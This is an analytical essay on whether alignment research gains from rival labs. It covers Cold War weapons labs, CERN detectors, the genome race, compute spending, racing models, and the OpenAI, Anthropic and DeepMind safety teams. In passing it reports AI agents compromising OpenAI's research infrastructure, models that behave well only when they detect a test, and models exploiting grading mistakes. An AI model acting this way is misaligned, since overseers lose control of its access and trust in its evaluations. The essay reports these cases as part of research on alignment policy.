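Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) credits the rivalry with much smaller warheads and better safety systems. It also describes how the laboratories criticized each other's work. When a test failed, they shared the results to find the flaw, and Los Alamos showed that a laser Livermore was developing, powered by a nuclear explosion, was infeasible.

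The laboratories stayed different partly because the government wanted Livermore to work on designs unlike those at Los Alamos. Sybil Francis's thesis *Warhead politics* also attributes this to congressional support for competition and to an informal rule against duplication, a kind of rule that nobody can impose on AI companies.

It is hard to say how much of this success came from having two laboratories. The National Academies committee relied on its members' experience and discussions with laboratory experts. It had no similar program with only one laboratory for comparison, as even the Soviet Union set up a second weapons laboratory in 1955.

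Until a moratorium began in 1992, the laboratories could settle an argument about a design with a nuclear test. The United States had carried out 1,032 of them by then. Designers have since had to rely on computer models, old test data, partial experiments and one another's criticism. Alignment is closer to this later period, because researchers can't safely run the decisive test on a system much more capable than today's.

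The National Academies committee found that peer review at the nuclear weapons laboratories was in good shape. It recommended that Los Alamos and Livermore keep independent design teams with different methods so that each could check the other's work. Weapons designers can compare their models with data from hundreds of past explosions, but alignment researchers have no such data for future AI systems. Rivals can also raise false alarms. Washington Monthly describes how Livermore scientists wrongly judged Los Alamos's W88 warhead to be unsafe.

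A later contest shows how rivalry can get in the way of criticism. The government asked both teams to design a Reliable Replacement Warhead that it could certify without a nuclear test. Both produced innovative designs, but their experts had no chance to criticize each other's ideas or respond to criticism before presenting the final versions. The way the study was run caused deep resentment, and the committee thought the lack of mutual review had reduced the study's value. For future contests, it wanted the government to set written selection criteria in advance and have the rivals review each other's work before anyone presented results to outsiders. Two alignment teams could do this whether or not they shared an employer.

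Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of warheads, got independent reviews within one organization. In the 1990s it relied on its New Mexico and California sites to check each other's work, and kept their weapons teams in separate places and under separate management. When the California site had too little design work to maintain its expertise, Sandia sometimes gave it work that the New Mexico site had been doing. A frontier lab could protect a small alignment team in the same way, although its managers would have to accept some inefficiency.

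### Two detectors on one accelerator

CERN planned from the start to have rival teams at its Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together inside several detectors. ATLAS and CMS are the two general-purpose detectors, and each has its own collaboration of about 3,000 scientists. Each detector cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs, and public agencies in many countries paid most of that. CERN decided how much duplication it wanted in the 1990s, when it chose these two and turned down another proposal.

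The collaborations built quite different detectors. CMS bends the paths of particles with one powerful cylindrical magnet, while ATLAS combines a weaker one with large ring-shaped magnets farther out. CMS measures photons with crystals and ATLAS with liquid argon. A fault in one detector is therefore unlikely to appear in the other.

In 2012 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations were both looking for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in the 1960s. They worked separately, and CMS also made its own analysts fix their methods before they looked at the crucial data. On July 4 both teams presented signals of about five standard deviations at nearly the same mass. Background noise alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. Each team checked the other's result by measuring the same thing with different equipment, without going through the other's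 analysis line by line.

A second team can be worth the money even when a third may not be. Suppose each team has a 2 percent chance of producing a false signal through its own mistake, and there is a 1 percent chance of a mistake that misleads every team, for example in the theory or software they share. The chance of a false discovery is about 3 percent with one team, but just over 1 percent if two teams have to agree. Requiring a third team to agree would reduce it by only another 0.04 percentage points, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from mistakes that mislead every team.

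Rival teams can also agree by coincidence. In December 2015 both collaborations reported weak hints of a new particle at about six times the mass of the Higgs, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it. The hints disappeared in 2016 when more data came in.

One detector would very likely have found the Higgs at about the same time, since each reached roughly five standard deviations from its own collision data. The second detector gave physicists more reason to believe the result, and competition pushed both teams to work quickly. No one can know whether a single collaboration would have been as careful, or whether one detector with twice the money would have been better.

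The collaborations shared the most expensive machine but had separate leaders and methods. Two independent alignment teams could likewise study the same frontier model without paying to train a second one. Anything unusual about that model could affect both teams' results, so important results would be worth repeating on another model.

### The race for the genome

The Human Genome Project started in 1990 with money mainly from the US government and, in Britain, from the Wellcome Trust, a charity. Its leaders expected to finish in 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a company that made sequencing machines founded Celera, which promised to sequence the genome in about three years for much less money. Celera broke the whole genome into small fragments and used computers to put them back together. The public project first divided the genome into larger pieces whose positions it knew,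 then sequenced each piece.

Within months of Celera's launch, the leaders of the public Human Genome Project moved their target up to 2003, and they later promised a rough draft by 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. The timing strongly suggests that Celera sped up the public project, although better machines, which Celera's parent company sold to both sides, would have helped anyway.

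The public project released new sequence data within a day. Celera used these data in its own assembly but sold access to its results, much like the secretive group in Wu and O'Connor's model. Celera's use of public data also made it harder to compare the methods. In 2002 Robert Waterston, Eric Lander and John Sulston, three leaders of the public project, argued that Celera had relied on public data too heavily for its draft to count as an independent test of its approach. Celera's scientists disagreed.

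Celera held rights over the genes it sequenced first until the public project sequenced them again, which took up to two years. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) estimates that these temporary rights reduced later research and product development on the genes by 20 to 30 percent, and that the effect persisted after the rights ended. She found the reduction across a range of statistical approaches, which makes it less likely that Celera's genes were just less interesting.

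Her estimate compares Celera's genes with what would have happened if they had always been public, but without Celera, scientists might have had to wait longer for them. Suppose Celera made a gene available two years early, but research on it then ran at 75 percent of the normal rate. After T years, scientists would have done 0.75T years' worth of research, compared with T − 2 without Celera. The total would be higher with Celera until year eight and lower after that. Nobody knows how large the real head start was, or how long the public project would have taken without a competitor, so it is unclear whether the race helped research overall.

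Williams's result suggests that even brief secrecy can do lasting harm to alignment research. If a lab keeps a useful dataset or tool private for two years, other researchers may build their projects around something else and never switch, even after the lab releases it.

### What these programs had that alignment lacks

These programs differ from alignment mainly in that people could usually tell when something had worked. Koon produced a tenth of the expected yield, so nobody at Livermore could argue that it had succeeded. The commission could be patient with the laboratory because further tests would show whether it was improving. Alignment has no test that clear, so a patient funder would have more trouble telling a laboratory that will improve, as Livermore did, from one that won't.

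Public funders also had powers that no one has over competing AI companies. The Atomic Energy Commission could keep a failing laboratory open while its older rival sought control of it, and Groves could use one method to supply another. ATLAS and CMS had many funders, all of whom depended on CERN's accelerator. A government or foundation could have similar power over specialist alignment groups, but it would have much less over frontier labs that pay for their own compute.

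Most of these teams had no ordinary customers. Celera did, and it restricted access to its data so it could sell that access. Livermore served the armed forces, and its willingness to build what they wanted gave it an advantage over Los Alamos. AI labs' customers mostly pay for capable models, so competition between labs will tend to reward capability work, even if a lab's founders left another lab to pursue a safer approach.

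These four cases are also famous partly because they went well. Historians would probably give less attention to a second team that spent a lot of money and found nothing, so these cases can't show how often a rival team is worth the cost.

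## How much capability work does a second lab duplicate?

The US government set up Livermore because it wanted more weapons design, and that was the new laboratory's main work. By contrast, an alignment group that becomes a frontier lab has to do a great deal of capability work to get a model worth studying, much of it similar to what other labs have already done. Some of the people who most want its alignment research would rather nobody did capability work at all.

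### What a new lab has to build again

A new group may be able to query another lab's frontier model, but it can rarely retrain the model or study its internals. Open-weight models allow both, but they are less capable. According to *Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026 scored about as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. A group that expects the important failures to show up first in the most capable systems will want a more capable model, and may have to build it.

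A second lab has to start nearly from scratch. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI without chips, data or GPT-3, so their new company had to collect its own training data and write its own software for running one training job across thousands of chips. But they had just built GPT-3 and presumably didn't need to rediscover how, so a spinoff probably repeats less work than a company of newcomers would.

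Most of the research cost comes before the training run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

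A second lab might skip some of this by learning which ideas work from publications, rumors or the behavior of the first lab's models. It might then pay little more than the cost of the final run, perhaps a tenth of what the first lab spent. If so, companies behind the frontier would put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. Denain and Wu checked this for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax's share, 22.6 percent, fits the prediction, but Z.ai's, 12.3 percent, is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one family of video models and could be as low as 12 percent without it. It is still unclear how much exploration a follower avoids, and a lab at the frontier has fewer labs to learn from.

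The new lab also needs products to pay for all this. R&D World quotes Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, calling training and serving models "a really big upfront cost". In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest labs plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits. A company in this position has to keep customers who could switch to OpenAI, and its alignment research comes to depend on those sales.

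Data centers are a partial exception, because labs can rent them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center built by its competitor xAI, and part of a second one. The arrangement is a little like ATLAS and CMS sharing an accelerator, but Anthropic pays xAI up to $15 billion a year.

### Where the compute money goes

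Only part of a lab's compute spending can duplicate another lab's. When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic answers the questions OpenAI would have answered, and the work is still done once. But both labs may run the same experiment, so the share of compute spending that goes to R&D matters more than the total.

The figures for OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 come from documents that the company showed investors and that journalists later saw. According to Epoch AI, they show $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users) and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the actual research spending $2 billion and total R&D about $5 billion, or 74 percent of the compute bill. The share would be 69 percent with one year and 77 percent with three, so the assumption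 makes little difference. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The R&D budget still grew. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for the year, up from $5 billion.

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, and calls the result somewhat speculative. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026 for its stock market listing, is a firmer source. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers took up at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at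 most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in that half-year, or at least $6.5 billion, therefore went to something else.

| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | R&D |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | R&D |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | R&D |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
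| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

The 73 percent in the last row covers more than capability research. As Gan points out, it includes free users and the company's own use of its models, and all these totals include some safety work. If free users and internal use took 20 percent of the compute, for example, R&D could be as low as 53 percent. Anthropic may not have an exact split, since the filing says the company assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

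The two companies' shares aren't strictly comparable either. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to both labs' models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. Epoch AI has estimated elsewhere that including the compute Microsoft uses for those sales would raise OpenAI's total by around a quarter. If R&D was half of the compute OpenAI counted in 2025, it would be 40 percent of that larger total.

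Still, the amounts are now so large that the uncertainty about shares matters little. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If only half of that was R&D, the company spent about as much on R&D compute in three months as OpenAI did in all of 2024.

### How much of it is the same work?

Two labs that each spend $5 billion on R&D may learn different things. Suppose there are 1,000 promising ideas for improving a model, all cost the same to test, and each lab can afford to test 300.

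| How the labs choose | Ideas both labs test | Different ideas tested | Share of joint spending on repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| They divide the list between them | 0 | 600 | 0% |
| Each picks at random | 90 | 510 | 15% |
| Both test mostly the obvious ideas | 250 | 350 | 42% |

Doubling the spending doubles the number of ideas tested in the first row but raises it by only a sixth in the last. Real labs are probably closer to the last row than the first, since they hire from the same places and read the same papers. But labs don't publish lists of their experiments, especially the failed ones, so outsiders can't calculate the real overlap. They can't work it out from Anthropic's $6.5 billion either, because that figure is a minimum for everything except serving paying customers, and it combines research with free users and internal use.

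Repeating an experiment can be useful because it adds evidence. If an idea has an even chance of working and an experiment gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, one success raises the chance to 90 percent and a second, independent success raises it to about 99. But only someone who sees both results gets this benefit, and rival labs mostly keep theirs private.

When labs do publish, repeating another lab's work can be very useful. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included several of Anthropic's future founders published "scaling laws", formulas for how a language model improves with more data, compute and parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). The group advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later DeepMind reexamined the question by training more than 400 models and found that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model.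 Its Chinchilla model, trained this way, beat a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute. DeepMind's correction made capability work more efficient for everyone, which an alignment group might not count as a benefit.

A second lab can also slow capability work if the two labs have to split a fixed supply of chips. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. One lab whose compute doubles every six months takes 18 months to get from an AI system that can automate coding to one that dominates top human experts. With half the research compute, it would take 22.1 months. So splitting that lab's chips equally between two labs that learned nothing from each other would delay the more advanced system by about four months.

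Founders of new labs raise new money and rent more chips rather than dividing the first lab's supply, so the first lab keeps what it had. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a new lab has plenty to draw from other uses. Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. If speed depended less on compute, dividing the chips would slow research less.

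### A race with a disaster at the end

The larger worry is that a second lab changes how the first one behaves. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this as a race between several teams to build a very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e (enmity) is how much a team minds losing.

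Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the next team can win only by choosing a level below s − d. That would give it a payoff of nearly s − d, while letting the leader win would give it (1 − e)s. It will undercut the leader whenever

s − d > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > d/e

The leader therefore can't safely choose a level above d/e. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the winning system is safe with probability 0.4. If enmity is 0.5, the probability is 0.8.

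With μ = 4, which makes skill fairly important compared with corner-cutting, the average risk of disaster comes out as follows.

| Teams | Risk with enmity 1 | Risk with enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 12% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 5 | 45% | 27% |
| 6 | 50% | 31% |

In this model, adding a second team increases the risk much more than adding a sixth. OpenAI already had serious competitors at Google when Anthropic's founders left, so the model implies that their departure added less risk than the first rivalry had. Enmity between teams may matter more than the number of teams. Founders who leave because they don't trust a lab's leaders presumably mind a great deal if those leaders win, and whether their reasons are selfish or principled makes no difference in the model.

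The race is also more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 23 percent if both capabilities are public, but about 8 percent if each team knows only its own. A team that can see a rival close behind has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. This is an argument against publishing capability results, but it has little bearing on alignment results, which a rival can use to make its own system safer.

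In the model, precautions always slow a team down and protect only that team's own system. The model can therefore show how a second lab might raise the risk, but it leaves out alignment research that helps other teams, which is the main benefit a second alignment lab is supposed to bring. Its no-race case also has only one team, and that team has no reason to be careless.

### Rushed protein structures

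*Race to the Bottom*, by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, gives evidence that competition makes researchers hurry. It uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The archive records fairly objective measures of quality, such as how sharp the underlying data are and how well the proposed structure fits data the researchers had set aside.

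Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competitors, and the teams that solved them worked faster and produced lower-quality results. Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics consortia, which aim to map many proteins and whose members have less to gain from publishing first. The pattern was weaker in these consortia, as one would expect if racing caused much of the drop in quality.

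The priority rule, which Strevens credits with spreading scientists across approaches, therefore also seems to make them rush, especially on the most important questions. For alignment, this favors a shared lab. A manager can give one team a problem and promise that no other team in the lab will publish it first. Competing labs can't easily make that promise to each other.

A rushed protein structure does limited harm because another team can measure the protein again, but rushing a safety evaluation could clear a dangerous model for release. However, Hill and Stein studied competition for scientific credit, while AI companies also compete for customers, some of whom will leave a company whose model leaks their data or deletes their files.

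### Did Anthropic speed things up?

Critics in the AI safety community argue that Anthropic's founders accelerated the technology that worried them. They point to the founders' work on scaling laws and on GPT-3, which persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into large language models. Google's leaders still declined to concentrate their language-model research until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the critics doubt that someone else would have done the same work at about the same time. They add that the founders then started a competing company, which also had strong reasons to scale up.

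Most of this happened inside OpenAI before the split, so it isn't evidence about having two labs, though it may be a good argument against the founders' judgment. ChatGPT also came out months before Anthropic sold a model to the public. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and says it chose to use the model for safety research first.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT quickly in part because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic directly sped up its rival even while holding its own model back, much as public capabilities speed up rivals in the racing model. It may have brought the release forward by only a few weeks or months, since OpenAI already had the underlying model.

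Anthropic defends its capability work by arguing that serious safety research needs frontier models. Training on written principles works only if the model understands them, and some kinds of deception may appear only in a model capable enough to attempt them. An alignment lab therefore needs a very capable model, but not necessarily the best one. Much of the research might go almost as well on a model six months behind the frontier. Commercial pressure probably rules this out, because customers choosing a coding assistant have little reason to buy an older model.

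Anthropic also argues that it can push rivals to improve, the "race to the top" described earlier. Its registration statement gives some support to both sides. Gan notes that the company reports there that it has delayed releases and limited who could use new models at first, so that safety measures could keep up. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, takes the core business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning AI systems that improve AI systems, and notes the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to rivals. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, apart from measures such as letting outside evaluators work inside the company. A lab can therefore keep pace with its competitors even if it sincerely wants everyone to go slower.

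Anthropic probably sped up capability work to some extent, first by worrying OpenAI and later by spending tens of billions of dollars of its own. Whether its alignment research was worth the acceleration depends on how much of it would have happened anyway, at OpenAI or elsewhere. The critics and the company disagree about this at least as much as they disagree about the acceleration.

### One project or several?

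Some people would go much further than keeping two alignment teams together and merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines that idea. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and is unusually frank about how little anyone knows.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and governments could also limit racing between separate projects through regulation. A weak version of such limits exists in the White House accord that, as Gan describes, six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to let independent auditors assess their controls, but the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

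Forethought also explains more specifically how a race to the top could work. Competitors have a reason to scrutinize one another's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. They may also build safer systems, but only as far as customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can notice when a model makes things up, but they probably can't notice when it behaves well only if it detects a test. Competition is therefore least likely to help with the failures that alignment researchers worry about most.

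A merger's effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling compute would speed up American development. In Gan's model, combining two equal labs' chips shortens the timeline from 22.1 months back to 18. A country with a longer lead could more easily pause at a critical moment. But a merger could prompt China to centralize too, and a larger organization might be slower and less inventive. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also have trouble explaining a pause. The effect on security is equally uncertain, because thieves would have fewer systems to attack but each would be more valuable.

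Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. The government could impose checks on the project but could also remove them, whereas a company with competitors has to behave differently to survive.

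This is a reason to want several frontier labs even if every alignment researcher agreed, but it doesn't mean that each alignment agenda needs its own. Three or four labs, each with several agendas inside it, could be enough to keep power divided and to check one another's claims. A further lab would then have to justify its capability spending by what its researchers could learn that researchers at the existing labs couldn't.

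### When Google merged its two labs

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, the reverse of what happened at OpenAI. It had bought DeepMind, a London lab, in 2014 and had built Google Brain, a research team, itself. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, ran the new Google DeepMind, and Jeff Dean, who had led Google's research division, became chief scientist for the whole company.

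Before the merger, Alphabet was paying two labs to do much of the same work. DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021, and Google's research division announced PaLM, with 540 billion, the following April. The two labs don't seem to have coordinated closely. Only days before PaLM came out, DeepMind published its Chinchilla results, which suggested training a model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. PaLM had trained on fewer than 1.5 per parameter, presumably because its training began before its builders could use the finding. Labs with the same owner can therefore still duplicate each other's work, and a useful result from one may not reach the other in time.

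The merger pooled researchers, leadership and access to Google's compute. The combined lab's first big project was Gemini, a single family of models, which Google released that December. Google could presumably stop paying for two competing flagship models, although it has not published what it saved.

Much less is known about how the merger affected the variety of research. Google DeepMind still works on protein structures, weather forecasting, mathematics and robotics, as well as several approaches to AI safety. This range fits Seru's finding that research novelty did not fall after mergers within one industry. But there would be no record of an approach that someone at Brain would have tried in 2024 but didn't because the chips were being used for Gemini. Counting published papers wouldn't show whether variety fell, because the company also became more selective about what it published.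 The merger also came five months after ChatGPT, which would probably have pushed both labs toward the same kind of model even if Google had kept them separate.

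## Which alignment ideas get compute inside a frontier lab?

After Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind, a team with an unusual idea had one set of managers to ask for chips instead of two. Every alignment team in a shared lab similarly depends on that lab's managers for compute.

Anthropic's registration statement, as quoted by Gan, describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". Managers divide it among research, model development, customers and the company's own use of its models, and demand has historically exceeded supply. Giving interpretability researchers more chips therefore leaves fewer for other uses.

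OpenAI's managers reassess compute budgets every quarter. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that researchers who need more between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute. An alignment team may therefore have to justify its compute several times a year, in competition with colleagues whose projects are likely to produce results sooner.

Researchers' AI assistants now use computing power too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

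### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Its goal was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it on the problem. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

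One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could mean 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The promise also referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and labs' compute grows quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If the number of chips also tripled each year from the July 2023 amount, the team's share of OpenAI's total compute would have been as follows.

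| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then the remaining 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Even on the most generous reading, the team would have ended up with less than 1 percent of the company's chips.

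The team never got close to 20 percent in its first year either, according to all of the half-dozen people Kahn spoke to. Senior managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The *New Yorker* later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Under the last reading in the table, OpenAI could have claimed that it was still keeping its promise.

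The team did publish one well-known experiment, in December 2023. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, to imitate people supervising a system smarter than they are. GPT-4 did much better than its weak supervisor, and with an extra training technique it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The team could do this with models OpenAI already had, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

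In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever never returned to work. Five sources told Kahn that the team then had more trouble getting compute, though another said the problem had existed from the start. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. He and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute.

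OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in a public reply and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which in practice meant more work on models in development and less theoretical work on much more powerful ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division rather than keep them isolated.

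Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had presumably lost the argument over compute. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name, and later reporting supports it. The team very likely got far less than the public had been led to expect. The reason is less clear. Chips were scarce, and managers may have sincerely thought that other work would do more for safety.

### How OpenAI handles alignment now

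Disbanding a team doesn't necessarily end its research. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence were left, but that some of those 16 had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company broke up another alignment team, moved its members to other roles and made its former leader "chief futurist".

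A security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents compromised the company's research infrastructure, gave alignment work a stronger claim on chips. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave, and moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems before other research.

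OpenAI also applies its main alignment techniques, including training models to be more honest and discouraging them from exploiting mistakes in their grading, at more stages of training. This is close to the approach that Altman and Brockman described in 2024. Its advantage is that alignment researchers work on commercially important models, so managers have a reason to give them chips. The danger is that nobody has a protected budget for a problem that may appear only several model generations later. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a figure for alignment research as a whole.

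Alignment again has a powerful supporter at OpenAI. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). But Superalignment had Sutskever's support, and that didn't protect it once he lost his influence. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who helped define the field of alignment, to its board, partly to strengthen the Safety and Security Committee. A board committee is probably better able to block a dangerous release than to secure compute for an unpopular idea.

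Separate restrictions later that summer produced unusually good data on where chips go when safety rules stop a project. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on an upcoming model, Astra, because it might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the next week. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 percent.

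Researchers apparently found other uses for the chips almost immediately. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes the data as measuring what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is a little harsh, since the aim was to make work on Astra safer, and some of the replacement work may have been safety research. But an alignment team shouldn't expect to get the chips from a halted capability project unless someone has decided this in advance.

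### Anthropic's bets on easy and hard problems

*Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 Anthropic essay, explains the company's reasons for keeping several agendas by describing three possibilities. If alignment is fairly easy, existing methods such as RLHF and constitutional AI may be nearly enough. If it is hard but solvable, the field will need a lot more science, including interpretability and better ways to supervise capable systems. If it is close to impossible, a lab can do the most good by gathering evidence of this and persuading others to stop.

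Choosing a portfolio of alignment agendas makes sense because they are useful in different circumstances, but they differ greatly as investments for a company. Better training on written principles improves the product that customers pay for. Research showing that nobody should build the next model would threaten the company's revenue, and its managers would have to keep funding that research anyway.

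The essay doesn't show how Anthropic divides its compute among these possibilities. The company has since published a figure for all safety work combined. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, while AI-led research and development used about 12 percent.

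A single week may not be typical, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A researcher can train a probe with a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train a new model, so a lab could have a fifth of its researchers on safety and still report that safety used 6 percent of compute.

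The dollar amount is also large. If AI R&D took half of Anthropic's compute bill of almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 6 percent of that half would be about $300 million. That is more than two thirds of the company's total compute spending in 2023, which was $433 million by You's figures. Experiments on frontier models have also become more expensive, so the money buys less than it would have then.

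### DeepMind tests its own tool

Google DeepMind's shift away from sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool, is one of the clearest cases of a lab deciding to reduce its effort on an alignment method. A language model represents many concepts with overlapping patterns of internal activity, so any single number in that activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activity as a short list of active "features", each of which ideally stands for something a person can recognize.

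DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models. Training them took over a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3.

The team then tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical job, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. It compared probes trained on the model's raw activity with probes that could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. The raw-activity probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests missing from their training examples. The feature probes did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests, which matter most for safety. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published these results and announced that the team would give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

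The test was hard for sparse autoencoders because a simple probe is an obvious choice when researchers already know what they are looking for and have labeled examples. Many people hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal things nobody had thought to look for, and the team still considered them useful for exploration. The team continued with other kinds of interpretability research, and DeepMind released a second Gemma Scope in December 2025.

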